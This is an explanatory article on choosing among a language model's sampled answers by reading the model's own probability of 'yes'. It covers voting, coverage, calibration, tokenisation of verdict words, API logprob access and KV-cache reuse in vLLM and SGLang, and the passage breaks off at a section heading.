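# Choosing among a language model's sampled answers by the model's own yes-or-no verdict

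## Sampling many answers and the problem of picking one

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, so a user who asks the same question ten times can get ten different answers. On a hard question, some may be right and others wrong. The user wants one answer but usually has no answer key to check them against.

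One way to choose is to have the same model judge its own answers, which is called self-verification. The user asks the model whether each answer is correct, reads off the probability it gives to the word "yes", and keeps the answer for which that probability is highest. If a different model judges the answers, it is called cross-verification. Self-verification needs no human grader or second model, but it is only worth doing if the model can tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, which is far from guaranteed.

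### Why the same question gets different answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Before each new token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give the standard formula, in which z is a token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature:

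probability of a token = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 67%. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often at high temperatures. At temperature 0, which is known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the top token, so repeated runs produce the same text.

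At any higher temperature, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the token after that. Because each draw depends on all the text before it, a solution to a mathematics problem that opens with "Let x be the number of cows" may take a different route and reach a different result from one that opens with "In the morning". Each complete answer the model produces this way is a candidate.

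The probability of a candidate is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the candidate gets longer. For example, 300 tokens at 90% each give a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Programs therefore use the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum (here about −31.6).

### How a vote can lose the right answer

Zhang and colleagues print a school math problem that shows the difficulty. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. The model-written solution they reproduce misses the word "each" and applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, which gives a bundle price of $8 and savings of $42.

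Now imagine that a model attempts this problem ten times, with the following (invented) results:

| Final answer | Candidates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $42 | 5 | Overlooked "each" |
| $34 | 2 | Correct |
| $30 | 1 | Forgot the discount |
| $36 | 1 | Discounted Netflix as well |
| $44 | 1 | Left out the cost of Netflix |

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is correct. Tim's problem is covered, since two of the ten candidates are correct. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, even if fewer than half of the candidates reach it. Here it returns $42, which is wrong.

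Best-of-N, the more general approach, samples N candidates, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring. It would return $34 if either of the two correct solutions scored highest. The score might come from a separately trained model, the candidate's log-probability, or the model's own answer to the question "is this correct?"

Voting is still a strong method, and a judge is worth using only if it does better. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Weighting each vote by the candidate's length-adjusted probability made almost no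 difference (74.1%), because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

Voting can fail when many of the model's mistakes give the same wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote less likely to be right. Suppose the model's long-run frequencies match the table, so that it answers $42 half the time and the correct $34 a fifth of the time. A single attempt is then right 20% of the time, while a vote over a thousand attempts is practically never right.

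Coverage, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds, rises with N. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, coverage is 1 − (1 − s)^N. With s at 20%, coverage is 89% for ten attempts and above 99.9% for forty.

This formula holds for a single problem, but applying it to a model's average success rate over a whole benchmark overestimates coverage. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest also averages 20%, but ten attempts cover just under 50% of the problems, because more sampling doesn't help with the half it can't solve. Bay and Yearick show that any variation in difficulty makes coverage lower than the formula predicts.

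### How much goes unclaimed

Even for strong models, coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers a system returns. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 hand-made computing tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system, and a suite of automatic tests decides whether each task is complete (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the runs of every system on the benchmark's public leaderboard and found that 88 of the 89 tasks had been solved by at least one run, so a perfect judge picking from that pool would score 98.9%.

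That pool mixes many models, so it overstates what any one of them could reach alone. In the same work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks in an average run and 92.1% in at least one of five runs. Selecting runs with an elaborate scoring method that used a different model as the judge raised the solve rate to 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 points out of a possible 9.

Results in mathematics are similar. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and sampled 16 responses from each model to each problem. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the responses in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time. A good judge could therefore correct many failed votes, but in more than half of them even a perfect judge would have had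 only wrong answers to choose from.

The gap is wider for older and smaller models. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 500 competition-style problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% and had nearly reached that level by the 64th attempt.

This also happens in problems that don't end in a number. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies models that must find the right point to click on a computer screen. With eight samples, the share of tasks with at least one correct point was 5.1 to 11 percentage points above greedy accuracy, depending on the model. Choosing the most central of the eight points, roughly the equivalent of voting for this kind of task, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. Correct points were often too rare among the samples for such a method to find them.

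Terminal-Bench has a test suite, and formal proofs have proof checkers. With a reliable checker, accuracy equals coverage, because the checker can pick out a correct answer whenever the model has sampled one. Most questions people ask a model have no such checker, which is the reason to consider having the model judge its own answers.

### Is checking easier than solving?

People use this method in the hope that a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. This is reasonable to expect because a solution takes hundreds of tokens, any of which can be wrong, whereas a verdict is a choice between two words.

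Sudoku is a standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. To check a completed 4-by-4 grid, one looks for repeated digits in the four rows, four columns and four boxes, and confirms that the given digits are still in place. Solving the puzzle may take a good deal of trial and error. For grids of arbitrary size, solving is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the grid grows, while the work of checking grows only modestly.

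Yet a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a given model to check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models solve 288 small Sudoku puzzles many times each and judge their own solutions. The largest version of Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba, got 8.8% of its attempts right, but about 26% of the attempts that passed its own check were right. The next-largest version got 2.1% right and gained nothing from checking. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues guessed that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but hardly any checked Sudoku.

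It is much more doubtful that a model's own verdict helps when the question asks for an obscure fact. The answer to who won a minor election a century ago is just a name, with no working to inspect. A model that doesn't have the fact stored seems to have nothing to check the name against. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 trivia questions, using the probability of the word "Correct" as the score. Keeping only the high-scoring answers improved accuracy by less than one point at every model size, including a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly.

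More recent work suggests that this is too pessimistic for facts that a model has half learned. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. With more exposure to a fact, the models generally went from neither recognising nor recalling it, to only recognising it, to usually doing both. The pattern was similar for real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

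This is evidence of a gap between recognition and recall, but the setting was easier than self-verification because the researchers supplied the false scores. In self-verification, the false answers come from the model itself, so they are answers it was already likely to give. Some wrong answers are much harder to reject than others. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

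### Measuring a judge

A judge can reject correct candidates or accept wrong ones, so researchers measure the two errors separately. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. In Tim's case, a judge that also overlooked the word "each" might accept the two correct solutions and all five that reach $42, but reject the other three. Its true-positive rate would be 100%, and its false-positive rate five out of eight, or 63%.

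Those rates need a cut-off between accepting and rejecting, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a judge that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring candidate is correct. Tim's ten candidates contain 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. If one wrong $42 solution scored highest and the two correct ones came next, 14 of those pairs would be in the right order. The AUROC would be 0.875, but best-of-N would still return $42.

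A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the candidates it scores at 80% are correct. Halving every score would leave the judge poorly calibrated but wouldn't change how it ranks the candidates, so its AUROC and its choice of candidate would stay the same. Calibration matters when a user wants to know whether even the best candidate is good enough to use.

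### From trained verifiers to the model's own verdict

Modern work on this problem starts with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which released GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained a separate model, a verifier, to judge solutions to them. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a new problem the verifier ranked 100 fresh solutions and the system returned the top one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. One reason they gave was that verification is generally simpler than generation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) dropped the separate verifier and asked a model for the probability that its own proposed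 answer was true. Sampling meanwhile became much cheaper, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions per problem, which made clear the need for a good way to choose among them. In the same year Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a model to judge solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues had, but it gave its judgement as ordinary text. The prompt ended with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the score was the probability of "Yes" as the next token.

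## Asking whether an answer is correct and reading the probability of "yes"

If a prompt ends with a yes-or-no question, a program can get the model's verdict without generating any text, by reading the probability of "Yes" as the next token once the model has processed the prompt.

### From a candidate to a number

Take Tim's cable problem again, and suppose the model has written a candidate that reaches $34. A program builds a second prompt from the problem, the candidate and a verification question, here the one that Zhang and colleagues used:

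```
Problem: Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He now pays $10 for
Netflix, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each
but come with a 20% discount. How much does he save?
Solution: The bundle costs $20 x 0.8 = $16. Tim pays $10 + $16 = $26,
so he saves $60 - $26 = $34.
Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?
```

The model processes this prompt in one forward pass, a single run of its computation that produces probabilities for the next token. These might be 80% for "Yes", 15% for "No" and 5% for everything else. The program records the 80% as the candidate's score. It scores the other candidates the same way, changing only the solution in the prompt, and returns the one with the highest score. Writing a 300-token solution takes about 300 forward passes, one per token, while the verdict takes only one, although that pass has to cover the whole prompt.

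If the program instead let the model write "Yes" or "No" and kept the candidates it accepted, it would lose information. Under greedy decoding, a candidate with a yes probability of 51% and one with 99% both get a "Yes", so if the model accepted seven of ten candidates, the user would have no way to choose among the seven. The probability also stays almost exactly the same from one run to the next, whereas a sampled verdict can change.

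This prompt does not indicate that the model wrote the solution itself. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models usually cannot distinguish their own tokens from tokens that someone else supplied. Self-verification and cross-verification can therefore use exactly the same prompt.

### Ways of phrasing the question

Some researchers ask for "True" or "False" instead. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, did this with five small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and found that the usefulness of the score varied widely between tasks and models. A prompt in this style could end like this:

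```
Proposed answer: $34
Is the proposed answer correct? Reply True or False.
Answer:
```

Kadavath and colleagues put letters in front of the two options:

```
Proposed Answer: $34
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The score is then the probability of "(A)". Using letters reduces each option to a single symbol, so the probability doesn't spread across different ways of writing the same word, but the model must match each letter to the right verdict.

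Kadavath and colleagues settled on asking about one answer at a time after another format had failed. They had replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" to test whether a model can tell that all the other options are wrong. Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely, although it could compare concrete options with each other.

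Another version of the prompt lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model has to judge James Monroe. The extra samples improved the verdicts considerably on tasks with short answers, but helped less with code and with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The list also shows the model which answer came up most often, so the resulting score is partly a majority vote. It makes sense to show the same list each time when comparing scores between candidates.

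### One word, several tokens

A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same word. "Yes", "yes", "YES" and " Yes" with a leading space can each be a separate token with its own logit. A program that looks up only one of them may miss much of the probability of "yes".

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for " Yes", 1.0 for "Yes" and 2.2 for " No", and every other form has negligible probability. If the program compares only the most likely form of each word, it picks "No", because 2.2 is greater than 2.0. But the next token can be only one of these forms, so the probabilities of the two forms of "Yes" add up. The exponentials of their logits are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, compared with 9.03 for " No", so "Yes" is slightly more likely overall.

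Programmers usually do this sum on the logit scale, with a function called log-sum-exp:

L(yes) = log of the sum of exp(z) over all tokens that mean "yes"

Here L(yes) is 2.31 and L(no) is 2.20. Phalod computes the same two quantities for "True" and "False", counting forms with a leading space and forms in capitals. The code subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials and adds it back at the end, because the exponential of a large logit can be too large for the computer to store.

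The method requires each verdict word to be a single token. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "Incorrect" into "In" and "correct". The probability of "In" would then also include replies that begin "In this solution", whatever their verdict. Phalod's code switches to "1" and "0" if the vocabulary has no usable "True" and "False" tokens.

Lettered options have a similar problem, because "(A)" and "(B)" both start with a bracket. If the tokeniser treats the bracket as a separate token, nearly all the probability after "The proposed answer is:" may go to the bracket, whichever verdict the model favours. The user can fix this by ending the prompt with the opening bracket, so that the next token is the letter.

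A space at the end of the prompt affects which token is likely to come next. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Answer: Yes" becomes "Answer", ":" and " Yes". The natural next token after the colon is therefore " Yes". If the prompt already ends in a space, the natural continuation is "Yes" without one, but the model has probably seen few examples of that arrangement in training.

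Phalod ended the prompt with a space to make the tokenisation of the next word more stable, and still summed the probabilities of the forms with and without a leading space. Summing counts both forms, but it can't undo any effect the unusual trailing space has on the balance between "yes" and "no". Before running thousands of verdicts, it's sensible to print the ten most likely next tokens for a few prompts. If the list contains a form of "yes" that the program doesn't count, the scores will be wrong.

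### What to do with the other tokens

Once the program has added up the variants, it has a probability for yes, a probability for no, and a remainder that belongs to all other tokens. There are several ways to turn these into a score:

- raw score: log p(yes)
- normalised score: p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))
- log-odds: log p(yes) − log p(no)

The normalised score and the log-odds rank candidates identically, because the normalised score equals 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−log-odds)), which increases with the log-odds. At temperature 1, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits, L(yes) − L(no), because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels.

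The raw score can give a different ranking. Consider two invented candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| p(yes) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| p(no) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Other tokens | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| log p(yes) | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| Normalised score | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Log-odds | 0.69 | 2.40 |

A has a higher raw score than B, but B is clearly better on the other two scores. The raw score, the probability of "yes", equals the normalised score multiplied by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This gives 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.60 for A and 0.92 × 0.60 = 0.55 for B. The raw score therefore depends on both the model's verdict and how likely it is to give a one-word reply.

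Whether B should lose for this depends on what the other tokens are. If the 0.40 belongs to "The" or "Let", the model was probably about to write a sentence such as "The answer is correct" or to work through the problem before deciding. That is a difference in format and gives little evidence about B, so the normalised score is better. If the 0.40 belongs to "Almost" or "Partly", the model was about to qualify its verdict, which is a reason to doubt B. The raw score accounts for this because it treats every token other than "yes" as "no". A more careful program could count "Almost" and "Partly" as "no" and then normalise.

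The normalised score becomes unreliable when "yes" and "no" are both very unlikely. If "yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "no" has 0.0001, the normalised score is 0.95, even though the model would almost never have replied with either word, so it's worth recording their combined probability too. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well explanations help to predict a model's behaviour, divided the probability of yes-like tokens by the total for yes-like and no-like tokens, and reported that total separately. For one of the models, the prompt also described an assistant that always gives a simple yes or no, which should leave less probability for anything else.

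When the remainder is close to zero for every candidate, p(no) is almost exactly 1 − p(yes), so the choice of formula hardly affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues had trained their verifier to reply with exactly "Yes" or "No", so they could use the plain probability of "Yes". With an untrained judge, the normalised score is usually the safer default, provided someone has checked what the other tokens are.

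### Rescaling the scores

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so applying the same increasing function to all of them doesn't change the winner. For example, adding a constant to every log-odds leaves the choice the same. A model that says yes too readily can therefore still pick the right candidate, as long as the bias affects all candidates about equally.

Dividing every log-odds by a temperature is another such change, and it can make the probabilities better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. They found that the training had left the models' probabilities poorly calibrated, and attributed this to its tendency to push predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three evaluations.

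For the two candidates above, the same temperature lowers A's normalised score from 0.67 to 0.57 and B's from 0.92 to 0.72. B still scores higher, but a user who accepts only answers that score at least 0.8 would now reject it.

Rescaling can also change the result of a weighted vote, in which each final answer receives the sum of its candidates' scores. Suppose B, with a normalised score of 0.92, reaches $34, and two other candidates, with scores of 0.40 each, reach $42. The vote goes to $34, by 0.92 to 0.80. At a temperature of 2.5, B's score falls to 0.72 and the other two rise to 0.46 each, so $42 wins by 0.92 to 0.72. The candidates are still ranked in the same order, but the gap between B's score and the other two is smaller.

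The ranking can also change if the program divides all of the model's logits by a temperature before computing the raw yes probability, because the temperature changes the other tokens' probabilities as well. Suppose A's remaining 0.10 belongs to one token, while B's 0.40 is spread over forty tokens with 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, those forty tokens lose almost all their probability. The raw yes probability becomes 0.78 for A and 0.98 for B, which reverses their order. Computing the log-odds first and rescaling them afterwards avoids this.

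Lin's *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs* describes how the grocery delivery company Instacart fills in product details such as flavour or number of sheets. A model first extracts a value from the product's text and images. In one example, the correct flavour is orange, but the description also mentions grape and strawberry, the product's other flavours. A second prompt gives the model the product information and the definition of the attribute, asks whether the extracted value is correct, and tells it to output "yes" or "no" first. The probability of "yes" becomes the confidence score, and human reviewers check and correct values that score below a threshold.

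This system accepts or questions a single value for each product, so it has no candidates to rank. If Instacart switched to a model whose scores all lay closer to 0.5, the same cut-off would send a different number of products to the reviewers, even if the new model ranked the products in the same order. A company that uses such a cut-off has to reset it, or recalibrate the scores, whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

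### Which interfaces show the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read every logit, but commercial interfaces show less. OpenAI's returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so when the probability of "yes" is very high, "no" may be missing from the list. The probability of "no" is then at most that of the twentieth token. If "yes" has probability 0.97 and the twentieth token 0.0001, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" is at least about 9.2, but its exact value is unknown. Several candidates like this can't be ranked by their log-odds.

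A more serious obstacle is that OpenAI withholds log-probabilities when a model reasons before it answers. Users of the previous generation of models complained about this on the company's forum. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who had turned reasoning off reported that the log-probabilities came back empty whenever the interface forced the output into a fixed data format. That user wanted a confidence score for a label, which is what self-verification needs.

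The restriction still applies to the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 states that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model, doesn't support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities from any request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

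A developer can still read the probability of "yes" from some of OpenAI's current models, but only with reasoning switched off. If GPT-6 Sol writes a solution with reasoning and then judges it without, it lacks an aid in judging that it had in writing. For Astra, the developer has to either do without the probability or read it from a different model, which would be cross-verification.

In October 2026 OpenAI also released a Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers and accepts up to 400 questions per request. The high limit would suit a long list of candidates, but the announcements don't mention probabilities, and plain yes-or-no answers would leave many candidates tied.

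At Google, access to log-probabilities depends on the interface as well as the model. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a forum thread started by Jiri_Podivin, explained that Gemini models didn't yet return log-probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply doesn't address Google's own interface.

### Sampling verdicts instead

If an interface returns only text, the user can ask the same verification question many times and calculate the share of "yes" replies. If the model replies directly and the sampling temperature is 1, this share estimates the probability of "yes". If the model reasons first, the share is an average over many lines of reasoning, which is a different quantity from the probability after a single forward pass.

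The user still has to decide how to treat replies that begin with some other word. Discarding them gives an estimate of the normalised score, and counting them as "no" gives one of the raw yes probability. Unlike a single next-token distribution, sampling also lets the model finish its sentence, so the user can count a reply like "The answer is correct" as a yes. For a candidate like B, with 40% of the probability on other tokens, this may show which of the two scores was closer to the truth.

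The main disadvantage is sampling error. If the true yes probability is p and the user collects k independent verdicts, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ k. In percentage points:

| Verdicts per candidate | True probability 50% | True probability 80% | True probability 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Each additional digit of precision requires a hundred times as many verdicts, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A small sample can also overstate the model's certainty. For example, a candidate with a true yes probability of 74% gets ten yeses out of ten about 5% of the time.

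Ten verdicts per candidate are often enough to separate candidates that are far apart. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 67% for A and 92% for B, and the user samples until each has ten verdicts, discarding replies other than yes or no. B gets more "yes" verdicts than A 88% of the time, the same number 8% of the time, and fewer 4% of the time. Candidates with true probabilities of 90% and 95% are much harder to tell apart. Each needs about 220 verdicts before the 5-point difference is twice its standard error.

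The problem gets worse with more candidates, because best-of-N picks the highest score and some weak candidates will score high by luck. If 20 wrong candidates each have a true yes probability of 60%, and each gets five verdicts, there is about an 80% chance that at least one scores five out of five. With 20 verdicts per candidate, the chance of any perfect score falls below 0.1%, but that takes 400 verdicts, whereas an interface that showed the probabilities would need only 20, one per candidate.

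## Reusing the computation for text that all the prompts share

Verification prompts for the same task are mostly identical. If the task is to fix a bug given a report and two source files, every prompt repeats the report and the files, and only the proposed fix changes. Without reuse, the model processes the shared text again for every candidate. Programs that run language models can avoid much of this work by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. How much they avoid depends mainly on the order of the pieces in the prompt.

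### What the model computes for each token

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. For the token at position t, with keys of length d:

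weight of token i = softmax of (query of t · key of i ÷ √d), over all i up to t

output at t = sum of (weight of i × value of i), over all i up to t

This step, called attention, carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A token's keys and values therefore stay the same however the text continues, so the program can store them in the KV cache. To extend the text by one token, the program computes a query, key and value for that token alone and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

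A second prompt can reuse the stored keys and values only up to the first token that differs. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the token itself and, in most models, its position. From the second layer on, they also depend on the earlier tokens, because the first layer's output mixes in information from them. If the price of Tim's cable package changes from $60 to $70, the stored keys and values for "Netflix" in the next sentence become wrong, even though the word hasn't changed. The program can keep what it stored for the text before the price but must recompute the rest.

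When prompts begin with identical text, reusing the computation for that text should leave the verdict unchanged apart from rounding. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, checked this on a small model by reusing caches that should not have changed its answers. Of 120 mathematics answers, 3 switched between right and wrong, probably because tiny numerical differences changed the model's choice between nearly tied tokens. When candidates are compared by their yes probabilities, rounding should matter only if two are almost tied.

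### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) describes two phases in running a model on a request. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the graphics processor (GPU) busy with arithmetic. During decode, it produces one token per step. Each step reads the model's weights and the cached keys and values from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model generates text.

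Reading the yes probability needs no decode steps, so prefill is almost all of the computation for a verdict. Prefix caching shortens prefill by keeping the KV cache after a request finishes, so that later requests with the same beginning can skip prefill for that part.

### Three ways to lay out the prompts

Take a task of 2,500 tokens, 32 candidates of 400 tokens each, and a verification question of 20 tokens. The number of tokens the model has to process for the verdicts depends on the layout:

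| Layout | Calculation | Newly processed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 32 × (2,500 + 400 + 20) | 93,440 |
| Fresh prompt with the task first | 2,500 + 32 × (400 + 20) | 15,940 |
| Question appended to the candidate | 32 × 20 | 640 |

A fresh prompt starts a new conversation that contains the task, then a candidate, then the question. The model processes the task once and reuses that computation for the other 31 candidates. If the prompt that produced the candidates began with the same 2,500 tokens, the task may already be in the cache, which leaves 13,440 tokens to process.

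When the yes-or-no question is appended to the conversation in which the model wrote the candidate, the cache already holds the task and all of the candidate except its last token, which the model has sampled but not yet processed. This cache can be reused only if the same model judges the candidate, because a model with different weights computes different keys and values. The candidate also appears in the conversation as the judge's own earlier reply, which may influence the verdict.

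Writing the candidates takes about 15,300 tokens, counting the task once and 32 candidates of 400 tokens each. Appended questions add about 4% to that, and fresh prompts roughly double it. Verification without any reuse takes six times as many tokens as writing the candidates. Verification accounts for a smaller share of the time than of the tokens, because a GPU processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates new ones.

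Fresh prompts can require less computation when the grading instructions are long. The instructions can go before the candidate in a fresh prompt, so the model processes them once. When the question is appended to the original conversation, the instructions have to come after the candidate, and the model processes them 32 times. In this example, appending requires more new tokens than fresh prompts once the instructions exceed about 490 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, appending takes 32,640 new tokens and fresh prompts take 16,940. Putting the instructions in the original prompt would avoid the repetition, but they would then also be in the model's context while it writes the candidates.

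The same applies to the list of "brainstormed ideas" that Kadavath and colleagues included in the judge's prompt. If every prompt has the same list in the same order before the candidate, the model has to process the list only once.

### What caching does not save

New tokens still have to attend to all the cached ones. We can count this work in pairs, each consisting of a token and an earlier token it attends to (or itself). The 32 prompts involve about 136 million pairs in each layer without reuse, 40 million with fresh prompts and 1.9 million with appended questions. Fresh prompts cut the number of processed tokens by a factor of 5.9 but the number of pairs by a factor of only 3.4. The difference hardly matters for short prompts, because most of the computation happens outside attention, but it matters more as the task gets longer.

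The cache also takes up memory. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, needs 128 KiB per token. The 2,500-token task occupies 313 MiB and each candidate 50 MiB, so the whole set takes about 1.9 GiB if the 32 candidates share one copy of the task, and 11.3 GiB if each has its own. The GPU they used, an NVIDIA L4 with 24 GB, has at most 8 GB left after loading the model.

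Caching also doesn't shorten any reasoning the judge writes. If the judge writes 500 tokens before each verdict, it generates 16,000 tokens in total, more than the 12,800 in all the candidates. The saving on the prompt may be barely noticeable by comparison.

### How vLLM and SGLang find shared text

vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines, programs that run language models for many requests at once. They look for shared beginnings in different ways.

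vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, explain what goes into it: the block's own tokens, the hash of the preceding block, and identifiers such as the name of any fine-tuned add-on. Because each hash includes the previous one, two blocks match only if everything before them matches as well. When a request finishes, its blocks return to the pool of free memory, but a new request can still reuse them until something overwrites them.

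vLLM reuses only full blocks. The 2,500-token task fills 156 blocks and leaves 4 tokens over, so the engine processes those 4 tokens again for every later candidate. With fresh prompts this raises the total from 15,940 to 16,064, which is less than 1%. With appended questions it raises 640 to 768.

SGLang stores the cache in a radix tree, where prompts share a path until their tokens differ. In the example, the task is the trunk, each candidate is a branch, and each verification question extends its candidate's branch. The engine matches a new prompt against the tree token by token and splits a branch where the prompt differs from it, so it can reuse a shared beginning of any length.

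*SGLang* (2023), which introduced the engine, uses a judging program as its running example. The program prompts the model with an image, an essay and a question about whether the two are related, then selects "yes" or "no" by probability. If the answer is yes, the program makes three copies of the prompt and has the model assess the essay's clarity, originality and evidence in parallel. All these requests can reuse the stored computation for the image and essay.

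### When the cache fills up

GPU memory fills quickly, so an engine has to delete, or evict, older entries. SGLang removes the least recently used leaf of the tree first. A counter on each part of the tree protects text that running requests still need. A shared task can't become a leaf while any of its candidates remain, so it normally stays in memory longer than they do.

This helps fresh prompts more than appended questions, which also need the candidates to stay in memory. If a program waits for all 32 candidates before asking about any of them, the engine may evict the earliest ones to make room for other requests. The model must then process 420 tokens for each evicted candidate, or 2,920 if the task was evicted too. Asking about each candidate as soon as it is complete reduces this risk.

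The order of requests also affects how much computation is reused. For a batch known in advance, *SGLang* proves that finishing one branch of the tree before starting the next maximizes the rate of reuse, provided the cache can hold the longest request. A program judging hundreds of tasks should therefore send all the verdict requests for one task together instead of cycling through the tasks.

On a busy server, giving priority to requests with a lot of cached text can delay the others. Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues (2026), in *Fairway*, found that the amount of uncached work can vary about a hundredfold between requests in a queue. In their simulation of a one-minute surge of questions about financial documents, serving the best-cached requests first gave a median wait for the first token of 0.8 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds in order of arrival. But it raised the 99th percentile of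 the wait from 7.8 seconds to between 15 and 42 seconds, depending on the exact rule. Their own scheduler limits how much work can go ahead of the oldest request. It kept the longest waits about as short as order of arrival did, and its median wait was a sixth as long. Verdict requests with only a few new tokens would do well under any rule that favours cached text.

### What sharing is worth in practice

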